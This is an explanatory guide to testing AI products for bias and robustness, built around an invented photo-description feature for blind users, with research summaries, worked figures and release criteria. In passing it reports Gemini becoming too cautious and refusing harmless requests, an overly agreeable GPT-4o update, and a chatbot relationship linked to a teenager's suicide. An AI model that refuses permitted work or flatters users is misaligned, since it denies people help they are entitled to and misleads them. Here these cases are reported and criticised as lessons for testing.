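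A third set of 900 texts covered other characteristics, such as religion and disability. In one text, two clients took a medical test and it was unclear which of them was positive, but the summary assigned the result to the gay client. Apple's model invented such a link in 15% of cases, and 72% of the invented links matched a stereotype. Google's Gemma3-1B, a third of the size, did so in only 6% of cases, and 59% of its invented links matched a stereotype. If each text counts once, the 59% is based on about 54 links, and its 95% interval of 46% to 71% includes 50%. The comparison is good evidence that Gemma invented fewer links, but weaker evidence that the links it invented were less biased.

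These rates apply to texts that AI Forensics wrote to provoke the failure, as AppleInsider's *Apple's AI summaries include racial gender biases* stresses. To take an invented figure, if one real message in 1,000 contained such an ambiguous pronoun, about one summary in 2,000 would contain a stereotyped guess. Across hundreds of millions of devices, that could still be a very large number of stereotyped summaries. AI Forensics also accessed the model through Apple's tools for outside developers. Apple adds safety training for individual features, so its own notification summaries may behave differently. The model also now has a successor.

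Teams can also easily overrate a good result in a counterfactual test. *Unlocking Apple's Private Cloud Compute* (2026) found that Apple's AI did not seem to judge résumés by names that suggested an applicant's race. The paper warns that a model can still discriminate through proxies, which are details that seem neutral but are more common in one group. A test that changes only the name keeps the school, address and writing style fixed, so it can't reveal bias that depends on them. Teams need separate tests that vary those details.

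Someone also has to decide which differences are harmful. *Adaptive Generation of Bias-Eliciting Questions for LLMs* (2025) had people use a five-level scale to compare a model's answers about, for example, women and men. The lowest level is for answers that differ only because they acknowledge bias, and the highest is for answers that stereotype without acknowledging it. The researchers included a pair of identical texts to catch careless raters. But the raters read summaries by GPT-5.2 instead of the full answers, so their scores also depend on what the summaries left out.

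### Whether the measures track harm

All these rates describe outputs, and a harmful-looking output does not necessarily harm anyone. In *Measuring What Matters*, Rismani, Shelby and colleagues (2025) examined how researchers connect outputs to harm. They collected 791 measures of AI ethics from 257 papers and placed each on a chain from a property of the system to a person's experience.

| Link in the chain | Photo feature (invented example) |
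|---|---|
| Attribute: a property someone can observe | How often descriptions mention skin colour |
| Measure: a number for it | The difference in that rate between groups |
| Criterion: the limit of what is acceptable | No more than five percentage points |
| Hazard: a state that could lead to harm | The feature singles out some groups |
| Harm: what a person goes through | A user's friend hears such a description and feels demeaned |

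Most of the measures applied to the early part of the chain. Of all the measures, 57% assessed the model and 43% its output, with some overlap, but only 25% assessed how users interact with the output. Only 27% came with an explicit criterion, so for the rest a team would have to decide how bad a score must be before it acts. The researchers found no case in which anyone had traced a measurement of one component, such as the model, to harm that users later experienced.

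The measures may still be useful, because a measure can track harm before anyone has proved that it does. The search mostly covered papers up to August 2023, before much of the work on chatbots, and could not include companies' internal research.

A team can test its measure on its own product by playing flagged and unflagged descriptions to a panel, without revealing which is which, and asking people what bothers them and what they would do after hearing each one. If the flagged descriptions bother people no more than the others, the measure is probably tracking the wrong thing. The panel should include people like those in the photos, because the person a description demeans is often a stranger rather than the user.

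### What happened to children

In *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice*, Jiao, Chen and colleagues (2026) collected 1,331 public reports of AI incidents involving children and classified each by the failure most directly involved.

| Main failure | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Design, deployment or oversight of the product | 779 | 59% |
| Misuse | 297 | 22% |
| Model behaviour | 196 | 15% |
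| Privacy and data handling | 59 | 4% |

The researchers conclude that testing a model is necessary but can't, by itself, anticipate the most commonly reported harms to children. In 2025, for example, a weapons detector at a school near Baltimore mistook a student's bag of crisps for a gun, and armed police handcuffed the student. Image models will occasionally make such mistakes, but the harm was severe because nobody had to confirm the alert before armed police responded. A test of the model would not have revealed the lack of a confirmation requirement.

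Despite its title, the study ran no benchmarks, so it can't show that the systems would have passed them. The shares also depend on how the researchers assigned a single cause to each incident. For example, students in the Spanish town of Almendralejo used an app to make fake nude pictures of their classmates in 2023, which the researchers count as malicious use. But a simple output test would have shown that the app produced such pictures from ordinary photos. Developers who wanted to prevent misuse may therefore have been able to foresee some of the 297 misuse cases easily by testing their products. Two coders' agreement on the type of failure was only 0.67 after correcting for chance, and the researchers treat those results as provisional.

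The girls in Almendralejo had never used the app, so a survey of its users would not have detected the harm to them. A survey of the photo feature's users would likewise miss harm to strangers who appear in photos.

### Harm that builds up

Some harms develop too slowly to appear in any single output. Jiao and colleagues describe a 14-year-old who died by suicide after a months-long relationship with a Character.AI chatbot. They classify the main failure as a design that encourages overreliance or misleads users with human-like behaviour. Every reply in such a relationship could pass a safety test even if the conversation as a whole did harm. Replies from an overly agreeable model, like the GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in 2025, may also each seem harmless.

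Incident databases probably also undercount slow harms such as dependence, which seldom produces a single event that a journalist can report. Even so, compulsive use is the most frequent psychological harm in the children's data, with 79 incidents. None of the 257 papers that Rismani and colleagues reviewed discussed how its measures could support long-term monitoring, although a few tracked energy use or carbon emissions over time.

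Jiao and colleagues recommend judging whole sessions as well as single replies. A team could have a language model play the user for 100 exchanges, then grade the entire transcript. It could also ask the chatbot the same sensitive question at the start and at the end, and compare the answers. Such tests are inexpensive and can show how the chatbot changes during a conversation, but finding out whether users lose sleep or stop seeing friends requires studying real people over weeks or months.

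Users of the photo feature may gradually come to trust it too much. To test for this, the team could ask its panel of blind and low-vision users for consent to insert a few wrong descriptions of harmless objects in the first and eighth weeks, then compare how many the users question each time.

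## Ranking failures, tracing causes and choosing a fix

Testing usually finds more failures than a team has time to fix. The photo feature gets 24% of dim photos and 40% of foil packs wrong, mentions skin colour for some people and not for others, and has smaller faults. The team has to decide which failure to work on first, find its cause, and choose a fix that doesn't create a worse problem.

### Which failure comes first

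The FMEA scores were guesses, but the team now has measured error rates. For each failure, it needs to know how bad the result could be, how many people it affects, how often it happens to them and whether they can tell it has happened. Suppose users take a million photos a month, and 30% of them are dim.

| Failure (invented monthly figures) | Likely worst result | Errors | Users affected | Share of errors users notice |
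|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong medicine name, foil pack in good light | Poisoning | 6,200 | 1,500 | 10% |
| Wrong medicine name, dim light | Poisoning | 4,000 | 2,500 | 10% |
| Other errors in dim light | Inconvenience | 68,000 | 40,000 | 50% |
| Wrong shirt colour | Embarrassment | 9,000 | 7,000 | 5% |

Ranking failures by severity first is safer than ranking them by number of errors, which would put shirt colours before medicine names. The other columns can then order failures of similar severity. Unnoticed errors should count for more, because a user who notices a wrong description can take another photo, while one who doesn't may swallow the wrong pill. Foil packs come first because they cause about 5,600 unnoticed errors a month, compared with 3,600 for medicines in dim light.

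Ranking failures by number of errors can give a different order from ranking them by number of users affected. Medicine errors in dim light affect more people, but each person affected by the foil packs gets about four wrong names a month, perhaps because they photograph the same pills every day. The team also had to split "dim photos" into two rows, because a single row would have hidden the 4,000 errors that could poison somebody among the many that are only a nuisance.

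Unequal mentions of skin colour don't fit this table because they mostly demean strangers who have never used the feature. The team can count the people in the photos instead of the users, but someone still has to weigh an insult to a stranger against a badly matched outfit.

### What a performance gap consists of

The same gap in error rate between two groups can have very different causes. *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?* (Chen, Johansson and Sontag, 2018) divides each group's error rate into three parts. It compares groups under the same conditions, whereas the earlier method breaks down a drop in performance from old conditions to new ones.

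Suppose the team trains the model behind the feature's nut warnings many times, each time on a new sample of packets, and records the majority answer for each test packet.

- Noise is the error that even the best possible predictor would make, because the input doesn't settle the answer. For example, half the ingredients list may be outside the picture.
- Bias is the error that arises when the majority answer differs from the best possible answer. "Bias" here is a statistical term and does not mean prejudice.
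- Variance is the error that arises when a single model departs from the majority answer because of the particular packets in its training sample.

For groups A and B, this gives:

error of a group = noise + bias + variance

gap = |(noise_A − noise_B) + (bias_A − bias_B) + (variance_A − variance_B)|

For yes-or-no answers, some of the variance counts as negative, because a model that departs from a wrong majority answer is right.

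| Part that differs most | Usual reason | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Bias | The model is too simple to fit one group well | Use a more flexible model |
| Variance | The training data contain too few examples of one group, or its examples vary more | Collect more examples of that group |
| Noise | The inputs contain less information about one group | Collect better or additional inputs |

Chen and colleagues also prove that if the noise differs between groups, no model can be expected to close the gap without new information unless it adds errors that the best possible predictor would not make. A team that forces equal error rates in that situation is likely to make the product worse for the group it served well.

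The parts are hard to measure separately. A team can estimate variance by retraining on different samples of its data. But nobody has the best possible predictor to compare with, so bias and noise often can't be estimated directly, as *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction* (2023) points out. A learning curve is a practical substitute. The team trains on increasing amounts of data, measures the error each time and fits a curve:

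error = *α* × *n*^(−*β*) + *δ*

Here *n* is the number of training examples, *α* and *β* describe how quickly the error falls, and *δ* is the error that would remain with unlimited data of the same kind. More data can reduce the first term but not *δ*, which combines noise and bias.

Suppose the training set has 5,000 dim photos and the fitted error curve is 8% + 16% × √(5,000/*n*) (invented, like all the feature's figures below). The error is now 24%. Reaching 14% would take about 35,600 dim photos, or 30,600 more, which would cost about $33,000 at GeoDE's price per image. Getting below 8% would require a different model or brighter pictures, however many similar photos the team added.

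Chen and colleagues tried this on US census records, with a model that predicted whether people earned more than $50,000. The model missed high earners more often among women than among men. This gap shrank by 40% when the training set grew from 1,000 to 10,000 people, but they estimated from the curves that about four percentage points would remain even with unlimited data. They then looked for the groups where the gap was largest. Among executives and managers, the model missed 41.2% of high-earning women and 15.7% of high-earning men. In other occupations, the figures were 54.3% and 46.1%. They suggest that "manager" may be too broad a category to predict women's pay, so more detailed job categories might help where adding people to the training set would not. In another dataset, of book reviews, they estimated that more reviews of books by authors of the less represented gender might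 remove the gap.

### How practitioners search for causes

Practitioners seldom work this systematically. In *Faulty or Ready?*, Balayn, Rikalo and colleagues (2023) interviewed 18 machine learning developers with varying experience of computer vision. In an imaginary case similar to the photo feature, an intern had trained a model on pictures from the web to tell kitchens, bedrooms and other rooms apart for blind people. The participants had to decide whether the company could deploy it. The researchers had planted clues to hidden problems. For example, the training pictures were bright and professional, while users would take everyday photos at home.

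Participants usually started with the confusion matrix, a table of how often the model mistakes each kind of room for another. The most experienced then proposed trying other model designs and training settings until the score rose, and looking at the pictures last. The least experienced mostly suspected the data. Three-quarters of participants with medium or high experience discussed searching for hidden failures only after the interviewer prompted them.

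Only three participants proposed testing a suspected cause without retraining. One suggested covering either the white or the non-white parts of a kitchen photo to see whether the model was relying on colour. Such a test takes minutes, while retraining can take days and may raise the score without revealing why. The participants were talking through a case and couldn't run the model, so they may test more carefully at work. But trained practitioners who didn't think of such a test in an interview may also miss it under a deadline.

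The photo team could test for glare in an afternoon by photographing 50 foil packs twice, once with a lamp reflecting off the foil and once with the lamp moved aside. If the errors fall from 20 to 4 when the lamp is moved, glare causes most of them. If they hardly change, the team should look at the small print or the pills instead.

### Collecting the missing data

Once the team knows that the model was trained on too few dim photos, the obvious fix is to collect more, so that the model can learn what objects look like in poor light. Collecting photos is slow and costs money, but it is the only fix to the model itself that adds information about the failing cases.

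Suppose the team adds the 30,600 low-light photos and retrains. Errors on dim photos fall from 24% to 14%, and errors on bright photos rise from 4% to 4.5%, because the model now divides its capacity differently. With 30% of users' photos dim, the error rate in use falls from 10.0% to 7.35%:

0.7 × 4.5% + 0.3 × 14% = 7.35%

Out of 10,000 photos, the new version correctly describes 300 dim ones that used to get a wrong description, but makes 35 more errors on bright ones. Most users gain, but those with less than about 5% dim photos get slightly more errors. The team should check which bright photos got worse. On the test set, the new version makes 45 more errors across 9,000 bright photos. If those were all on the set's 200 foil packs, the error rate there would rise from 40% to 62.5%, and the new version would be more dangerous despite its better average.

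One way to avoid the loss is to keep both versions on the phone and switch between them based on brightness. The error rate in use would then be 0.7 × 4% + 0.3 × 14% = 7.0%. The phone would need storage for a second model, and developers would have to test both models after every update.

### Reweighting and group DRO

Reweighting makes better use of the data a team already has. Ordinary training minimises the average loss, so a group that makes up 10% of the photos has 10% of the influence. Resampling reweights the groups by drawing equally from each, so bright and dim photos each have half the influence.

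Group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO) goes further and minimises the loss of whichever group is doing worst:

choose *θ* to minimise max over *g* of *L*_g(*θ*)

Here *θ* is the model's parameters and *L*_g(*θ*) is its average loss on the training examples in group *g*. In practice, the program keeps a weight for each group and raises it when that group's loss is high, so training concentrates on the group with the highest loss until another group's loss exceeds it.

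Group DRO minimizes only the loss of the worst-off group. Suppose one model gets 4.5% of bright photos and 14% of dim ones wrong, and another gets 9% and 13% wrong. If loss followed the error rate, group DRO would select the second model, because 13% is less than 14%. But in use that model would get 10.2% of photos wrong, slightly more than before the team made any fixes.

Group DRO also fails on large models unless the team restrains their training. *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019) tested the method on three datasets with spurious correlations. In one, most waterbirds appeared against water, and only 56 of 4,795 training pictures showed a waterbird on land. The models memorised those 56 pictures, so their training loss was close to zero and group DRO had almost no loss left to reduce. Stopping the training early prevented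 this.

| Accuracy on the worst group | Ordinary training | Group DRO, usual settings | Group DRO, stopped early |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birds and backgrounds | 60.0% | 76.9% | 86.0% |
| Hair colour in celebrity photos | 41.1% | 41.1% | 88.3% |
| Whether one sentence follows from another | 65.7% | 66.4% | 77.7% |

Average accuracy fell by one to four percentage points. Early stopping alone did not help, as a model trained the ordinary way and stopped early classified only 6.7% of the worst bird group correctly.

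### Which groups to use

Reweighting the groups that show a performance gap can make things worse. *Subgroups Matter for Robust Bias Mitigation* (Alloula, Jones and colleagues, 2025) describes a chest X-ray model that worked better for one sex. Rebalancing the data by sex did not help. Later work found that chest drains and wires appeared at different rates in men's and women's X-rays, and that the model was using them to predict disease. The gap disappeared when researchers balanced the test data for drains and wires.

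Alloula and colleagues recreated this situation in four image and text datasets, each with a misleading clue that was more common in one group of people than in the other. They applied four methods, including group DRO and resampling, and divided the data into groups in many ways. Dividing it by the two groups of people lowered overall performance in 10 of 16 experiments and made no difference in four. Dividing it by both the clue and the right answer generally helped. In one set of results, this halved the gap between the two groups of people, from 6.4 to 3.2 percentage points, while dividing the data by those groups widened the gap to 7.2.

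Reweighting can only change the mix of the groups it uses, so it can't help if the clue is just as misleading within each group. Random mistakes in the group labels did less damage than choosing the wrong groups. The researchers knew the cause of the bias because they had built it in themselves, but a product team seldom knows the cause. They advise investigating first, and perhaps not reweighting at all if nobody knows what causes the gap.

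The photo feature gets 14.2% of photos of people with the darkest skin tones wrong, and the team found that dim lighting could explain much of the gap between skin tones. Reweighting the photos by lighting is therefore more likely to help than reweighting them by skin tone, and the team should try it first. They should still measure the result by skin tone.

### Retraining only the last layer

A neural network can be thought of as a series of layers that extract features from the input, followed by a last layer that combines those features into an answer. A model that has learned a misleading clue may also have learned the right features but given them too little weight. *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (2022), the best-known proposal to exploit this, retrains only the last layer, which is fast and takes little compute. It uses a small dataset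 with equal numbers of examples from each group, preferably ones the model hasn't seen.

Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023), in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, found that retraining the last layer can improve accuracy on the worst group in medical data but still leaves the model open to spurious correlations. *Change is Hard* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) gives a reason to expect mixed results. Yang, Zhang and colleagues trained more than 10,000 models to compare 20 algorithms on 12 datasets. They also balanced the groups while training either the feature layers or the last layer, and compared the resulting worst-group accuracy with that of ordinary training.

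| Problem in the training data | Change from balancing the feature layers | Change from balancing the last layer |
|---|---|---|
| A misleading clue | −0.3 | +8.1 |
| Some answers much rarer than others | −0.2 | +11.9 |
| Some kinds of input much rarer than others | +1.1 | 0.0 |
| Some kinds of input missing altogether | −0.4 | −0.4 |

Dim photos are a rare kind of input, and the low-effort fix did not help with rare inputs. None of the methods reliably helped when a kind of input was missing from the training data. Pretraining on larger and more varied image collections consistently improved results for the worst-performing groups, which fits the case for collecting data.

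*Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (Delzer and Bender, 2026) tested harder cases, comparing five methods on image classifiers. In most of the datasets, the smallest groups had eight training examples each. On these datasets, retraining the last layer changed the average accuracy across groups by between −1.2 and +7.9 percentage points. On a real medical dataset with 93 examples in the smallest group, it raised that average by 10.2 points. The researchers had no spare data, so they retrained on images the model had already seen. The method might do better with spare data.

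Counterfactual knowledge distillation was the best method in six of the nine tests. It alters each picture just enough to change the model's prediction, and a teacher then judges whether the correct label has changed too. If it hasn't, the method adds the altered picture to the training data with its original label. This raised accuracy from 51.1% to 94.5% on one set of simple artificial images but didn't improve accuracy on one set of tissue images. The teacher in the experiments was a model trained on balanced data, which a team with this problem wouldn't have, so people would need to check the altered pictures.

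All this evidence comes from classifiers that choose between a few answers, so it applies fairly directly to the nut warnings. The methods may not work for a model that writes whole descriptions, because it has no short list of answers to rebalance.

### Separate thresholds and levelling down

A team can also change the score at which the feature acts, without changing the model. Suppose the feature misses nuts on 5% of English packets and 15% of German ones. If it warned at a lower score for German packets, it would miss fewer but also give more false warnings. The change takes minutes, but the phone has to identify which group each input belongs to. This is easy when the group is a packet's language, but using a user's ethnicity would be much harder to justify.

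Small groups are also harder to correct, because their error rates are uncertain. *Detecting and Mitigating Group Bias in Heterogeneous Treatment Effects* (2026) corrected predictions of how strongly different groups would respond to a treatment. Subtracting each group's estimated bias worked best for the largest group but made the most extreme error in one direction even larger. Corrections that allowed for the uncertainty did not increase that error. As with shrinkage, the team should adjust less when it has less data.

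If the team only wanted equal error rates, it could also raise the threshold for English packets until the feature missed nuts on 15% of those too. This would close the gap, but more people would eat something that could kill them. Philosophers call this levelling down. Brent Mittelstadt, Sandra Wachter and Chris Russell argued in 2023 that common methods for enforcing fairness often do this, and that researchers in the field don't do the measurement or analysis needed to justify it. They proposed "levelling up" instead, by setting a minimum standard the model must meet for every group. *OxonFair* (2024), a software toolkit, can enforce such a standard. One of its examples requires the model to catch at least 70% of the relevant cases in every group.

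Parts of the argument have good replies. *What's Distributive Justice Got to Do with It?* (2024) points out that "levelling up" is not a single criterion, because it doesn't specify what has to meet the minimum. A standard for missed nut warnings could lead to a different threshold than a standard for false ones. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) defends equality as a goal, provided that no group's results may fall below a baseline set for that group, which rules out levelling down.

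*Resource-constrained Fairness* (2024) distinguishes harm caused by the method from harm that scarcity makes unavoidable. When a hospital programme has a fixed number of places, giving more of them to sicker Black patients means giving fewer to white patients. Nut warnings aren't limited in number, so a team that makes them worse for English packets can't justify the harm by scarcity.

Levelling down has happened in practice. Under a legal settlement, Meta built a system to even out which groups of people see certain ads for opportunities. *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (2025) found that the system reduced the differences by the settlement's measures, but also raised advertisers' costs, so fewer people saw the ads. The settlement did not prohibit this.

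Retraining the photo feature on dim photos loses some accuracy on bright photos but gains much more on dim ones, so it is not levelling down. The new version would meet a maximum error rate of 15% for any level of light, which the old one would not, but it would break a rule that no group may get worse. The team should choose between such rules before it sees the results, so that it isn't tempted to pick one that its preferred version passes.

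### Block lists and Google Photos

Block lists and output filters are quick to add but don't change the model. An output filter uses a second model to check each output before it reaches the user.

In 2015, the software developer Jacky Alciné found that Google Photos had labelled pictures of Alciné and a friend, who are both Black, as "gorillas". Google apologised and removed the label. When Wired tested the service in 2018, searches for pandas and poodles worked, but searches for "gorilla", "chimp", "chimpanzee" and "monkey" returned nothing. The New York Times found in 2023 that the service still couldn't find gorillas. Google told the newspaper that the benefit of such labels did not outweigh the risk of harm.

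Removing the label was right as an emergency measure, because a missing label on a zoo photo does little harm compared with the insult. But the block was still in place eight years later, and outsiders couldn't tell whether the model had improved. Two former employees told the Times that the cause was too few photos of Black people in the training data, which a block list can't change. A model that confuses people with animals might also fail on the same people in ways that checking for forbidden words wouldn't reveal.

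The team could regularly test the model with the list switched off to see how often it still produces the blocked output, and use the results to judge when they can remove the block.

### Changing the interface or narrowing the feature

Some failures are easier to fix outside the model. For example, the spoken prompt to turn on a light would remove noise that retraining could not. If the prompt halved the share of dim photos, the newly lit ones did as well as other bright photos, and the error rate on dim photos stayed the same, the extra errors from dim light would also halve.

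| Change (invented figures) | Share of dim photos | Bright errors | Dim errors | Errors in use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 4% | 24% | 10.0% |
| New low-light data | 30% | 4.5% | 14% | 7.35% |
| Spoken prompt | 15% | 4% | 24% | 7.0% |
| Both | 15% | 4.5% | 14% | 5.9% |

By these figures, the prompt helps slightly more than spending $33,000 on photos would. But it shifts work to users, most often those with no sight, and that extra effort is itself a quality-of-service harm.

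The feature could also stop naming medicines on foil packs and ask for the cardboard box instead. In good light, this would prevent the 6,200 wrong names a month but also lose about 9,300 right ones. That is a reasonable trade when an error could poison somebody and the team has no better fix yet. Asking for the box works only if the phone can reliably recognise a foil pack.

Withdrawing a feature is the most drastic fix and sometimes the only safe one, as when Apple turned off its news summaries. Robertson and colleagues note that choosing a fix requires people with varied expertise, so engineers have to describe a failure by its effects on users.

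### Gemini's correction for diversity

Image generators tend to reproduce the stereotypes in their training data, for example by showing doctors as white men. Google tuned its Gemini model to show a range of people instead. In February 2024, users found that it did this for historical scenes as well, including the German soldiers mentioned earlier. Google stopped Gemini from generating pictures of people that month.

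Prabhakar Raghavan, then a senior vice president at Google, explained that the tuning had failed to account for requests that clearly should not show a range of people. The model had also become too cautious and refused some harmless requests. About six months later, Google began letting users generate pictures of people again, with a newer image model and at first only for paying users.

The original problem was real, but the team should have limited the correction to requests that left the person's appearance open, such as "a doctor". A test set of only such requests would have shown only improvement. The team also needed to test requests where the correction should have no effect, such as those for named historical groups or for people whose appearance the user had described.

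The photo team could make the same mistake with skin colour. Deleting every mention would remove the unequal descriptions, but also the ones a blind user needs when choosing make-up. For every fix, the team should write two sets of tests, one where the output should change and one where it should stay the same.

### Testing the fix on new data

A team that tries several fixes and keeps the best will overestimate how well that fix works. Suppose five retrained versions all have a true error rate of 14% on dim photos, and the team tests each on its own sample of 400. By chance, the lowest measured error rate will average about 12%. The team should use one set of photos to find the failure, another to choose the fix, and a third, taken from different people and untouched until then, to measure the result.

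Choosing a fix requires enough examples of the failing group. In most of Delzer and Bender's tests, the data for choosing between versions had only two examples from each of the smallest groups, so a group's accuracy could only be 0%, 50% or 100%. Some methods appeared to do better with inaccurate group labels than with correct ones. The researchers attributed this to unreliable selection. The measure used for choosing also matters. When Yang and colleagues had no group labels, choosing the version with the best accuracy on its worst answer category left the worst group's accuracy 1.8 percentage points below what the best possible choice would have given, while choosing by overall accuracy left it 15 points below.

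A fix can also work less well when the make-up of the group it was meant to help changes. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) proposes a training method and compares it with others on celebrity photos. One of the others, PDE, was slightly more accurate for the worst-performing group on the original test, but its accuracy fell by about 34.7% when the pictures within that group changed. The comparison may favour the paper's own method, but the lesson is plausible. New low-light photos taken in kitchens may not help in bedrooms, so the final test should include rooms, phones and lamps that the new training data lack.

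The team then has to repeat its earlier tests, as after any retraining. It needs about 240 new dim photos for each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the error rate from 24% to 14%. To detect the rise from 4% to 4.5% on bright photos as reliably, it would need about 25,600 photos for each version if the two versions described different photos. If both versions describe the same photos, the team can compare them photo by photo. Suppose the new version gets 150 of the 9,000 bright photos wrong that the old one got right, and the reverse happens for 105. A difference that large would arise by chance about once in 200 tests. The team should then read those 150 descriptions and count how many name a medicine.

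## Deciding whether to release

The photo team now has a retrained model, some unfixed failures and a launch date. A manager usually decides whether to release the feature, release part of it or wait. The manager typically ran none of the tests and will read two pages about them before deciding.

### A report a manager can use

Owotogbe and colleagues recommend that a report state the robustness claim, methods, findings, limitations and any unresolved problems. It should also identify the exact system, data and test conditions its conclusion applies to. Here is a short report for the photo feature.

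| Part | Photo feature, version 2 (invented) |
|---|---|
| Claim | At any level of light, no more than 15% of descriptions are wrong. When the feature names a medicine, no more than 1% of the names are wrong. |
| System | The retrained model, the confidence threshold, the spoken prompt to turn on a light, and the speech software |
| Conditions covered | Three phone models, five languages and five regions. The photos come from 500 blind and low-vision people and are new to the team. |
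| Known failures | The model misreads foil packs, so the feature asks for the box. It gets 150 of 9,000 bright photos wrong that version 1 got right, and four of those show medicines. |
| Fixes tried | Adding 30,600 low-light photos cut errors on dim photos from 24% to 14%. Reweighting the old photos by lighting cut them only to 21%. |
| Not tested | Other languages, phones more than four years old, and whether users grow too trusting over months. Only 120 photos show people with the darkest skin tones, too few to separate skin tone from lighting. |
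| Recommendation | Release the descriptions. Keep medicine names switched off. |

The results go in a second table, next to limits that the team set before the test.

| Measure (invented figures) | Limit | What must meet it | Result | 95% interval | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dim photos described wrongly | 15% | Measured rate | 14.0% (84 of 600) | 10.5% to 18.4% | Pass |
| Medicines named wrongly | 1% | Whole interval | 0.4% (2 of 500) | 0.1% to 1.4% | Fail |
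| Gap in error rate between users with no sight (7.0%) and some sight (5.0%) | 3 points | Measured gap | 2.0 points | −0.7 to 4.7 | Pass |
| Gap between groups in how often descriptions mention skin colour | 5 points | Whole interval | 1.0 point | −1.2 to 3.2 | Pass |

The intervals for dim photos and for the gap by sight allow for each person having taken six photos.

Medicine names fail even though the measured error rate is well under the limit. The team wanted firm evidence for anything that could poison somebody, and two errors in 500 packets are compatible with a true rate of 1.4%, which is above the limit. If the measured rate stayed at 0.4%, a fresh test on about 1,100 packets would be enough to pass. The team should fix that number in advance, because if it kept adding packets and checking the result, it could stop when the measured rate happened to be low.

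The row on what the team did not test is the easiest to leave out and often the most useful, because a manager who sees four measures will tend to assume they cover everything important. Owotogbe and colleagues also want reports to list parts that come from other companies. If the photo feature used another firm's speech software, the analysts should report that they could not inspect it and that an update could change the results.

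### Setting the limits first

An acceptance criterion is the condition a result has to satisfy to count as good enough, such as a maximum error rate. A team that chooses its criteria after seeing the results will usually choose ones the product meets. If the error rate on dim photos were 15.5%, someone would suggest that 16% is a reasonable limit, and few people would argue with a launch date approaching. The team should therefore write down and date the criteria before seeing the results, and require a written reason for any later change.

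It is easier to choose a limit on the error rate after estimating how many errors users would miss. If users photograph 50,000 medicine packets a month and notice a tenth of the wrong names, an error rate of 1% leaves 450 that they miss. A manager who sees that figure might prefer a limit of 0.1%. A stricter limit requires a bigger test, and to show that the feature meets this one, the team would need about 3,000 packets without a single error.

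The criterion also has to specify how to treat uncertainty. The table compares three rules for the 15% limit, using the same 600 dim photos. One version of the feature has a true error rate of 14% and should pass, and another has a rate of 17% and should not.

| Rule (approximate chances) | The 14% version passes | The 17% version passes |
|---|---|---|
| The whole interval must be below 15% | 6% | Under 1% |
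| The measured rate must be 15% or less | 69% | 18% |
| The measured rate must not be significantly above 15% | 99% | 83% |

The last rule, which resembles the one the National Physical Laboratory used for police facial recognition, lets most bad versions through. The first rule rejects nearly every version that is only slightly better than the limit. This is reasonable when an error could injure someone, but too strict when an error would only produce a bad description of a sofa.

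### Floors and gaps

A limit can be an absolute floor, which sets a minimum standard for every group, such as an error rate of 8% or less, or a maximum gap, which restricts how much results may differ between groups. A model can meet one of these limits and fail the other.

| Version (invented) | Errors, some sight | Errors, no sight | Floor: 8% or less for both | Gap: 3 points or less |
|---|---|---|---|---|
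| A | 5% | 7% | Pass | Pass |
| B | 2% | 6% | Pass | Fail |
| C | 10% | 11% | Fail | Pass |

The gap rule rejects Version B, even though it is better than A for everyone, and accepts Version C, even though it is the worst for everyone. For a product like this one, where a good description for one user doesn't make another user's description worse, the release decision should be based on the floor.

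Gaps between groups are still worth measuring. A company can set a floor so low that it never has to improve the product for the group it serves worst, and a gap shows that better performance is possible. Gaps also matter more when people compete for the same thing, as job applicants do. The photo team could block a release if any group falls below the floor, and assign a named person to investigate any gap of more than three points by a deadline.

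### Who decides

Apple's job postings for robustness analysts mention reporting findings and proposing fixes, but not the power to stop a launch. Owotogbe and colleagues recommend that a company specify who investigates a problem, who chooses the fix, who approves continued use if the problem remains, and who must be told. For the photo feature, the analyst could declare that a criterion has failed, and only a manager above the product team could overrule the analyst, in writing. This would keep the decision from being left to whoever has the most to lose from a delay.

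The review by Deng and colleagues shows that companies are far from such arrangements. It covers 161 studies, published from 2019 to August 2025, of people who do responsible AI work in industry. In the early studies, many practitioners had never tested for fairness, and those who had were often reacting to a scandal. Some found biases "by happenstance", and one company told staff to respond to public calamities instead of looking for harmful biases.

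In studies from 2023 onwards, practitioners describe dedicated testing pipelines, internal checklists and audits, and oversight boards drawn from several departments. Many use open-source fairness toolkits that few of their predecessors had heard of. Some teams keep databases of failures that users reported, and for some staff, good documentation counts towards their performance targets. Companies also involve users in testing more often, though usually after the main features are finished.

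Four things still get in the way:

- Training. More than 120 of the studies found that even people assigned to the work often lacked the expertise for it. Some ran every fairness metric in a toolkit without understanding them, then used the ones they picked to justify the model. Setting criteria in advance would make that harder.
- Authority. Review boards with outside members are rare, and those that exist often lack clear power or a place in the development process.
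- Incentives. More than 120 studies also reported that companies gave this work less priority than building and shipping AI. Product teams set the schedule, so evaluations were often superficial, and managers resisted work that would delay a launch.
- Tools. More than 100 studies found guidance and tools too general for the product at hand. Most tools test a model's outputs and offer little help with earlier choices, such as how to label the data. Teams building chatbots wanted ways to evaluate whole conversations, which standard fairness toolkits mostly lack.

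Deng and colleagues recommend building the checks into reviews that a product already has to pass, such as launch gates, because teams under pressure drop separate ones. They also describe how practitioners win managers' support by appealing to reputation, customer demand or regulation. An appeal to profit stops working when the harm costs the company little.

Most of this evidence comes from what practitioners told researchers. Interviews were the main method in 106 of the studies, and only two ran controlled experiments. The reported progress could partly reflect which companies let their staff talk to researchers. The number of studies that mention an obstacle also does not show how much damage it does. Few of the studies looked specifically at generative AI, so the findings may not carry over to the companies that build the largest models.

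### A survey about audits

Owotogbe and colleagues tried to establish what a robustness audit should include. They derived 43 requirements from 74 earlier studies and asked 128 practitioners to rate each from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". Of the 5,504 ratings, 81.2% were "agree" or "strongly agree". Agreement was 86.7% for documenting the risks, evidence and conclusions, and lowest, at 71.9%, for involving some stakeholders more than others according to risk.

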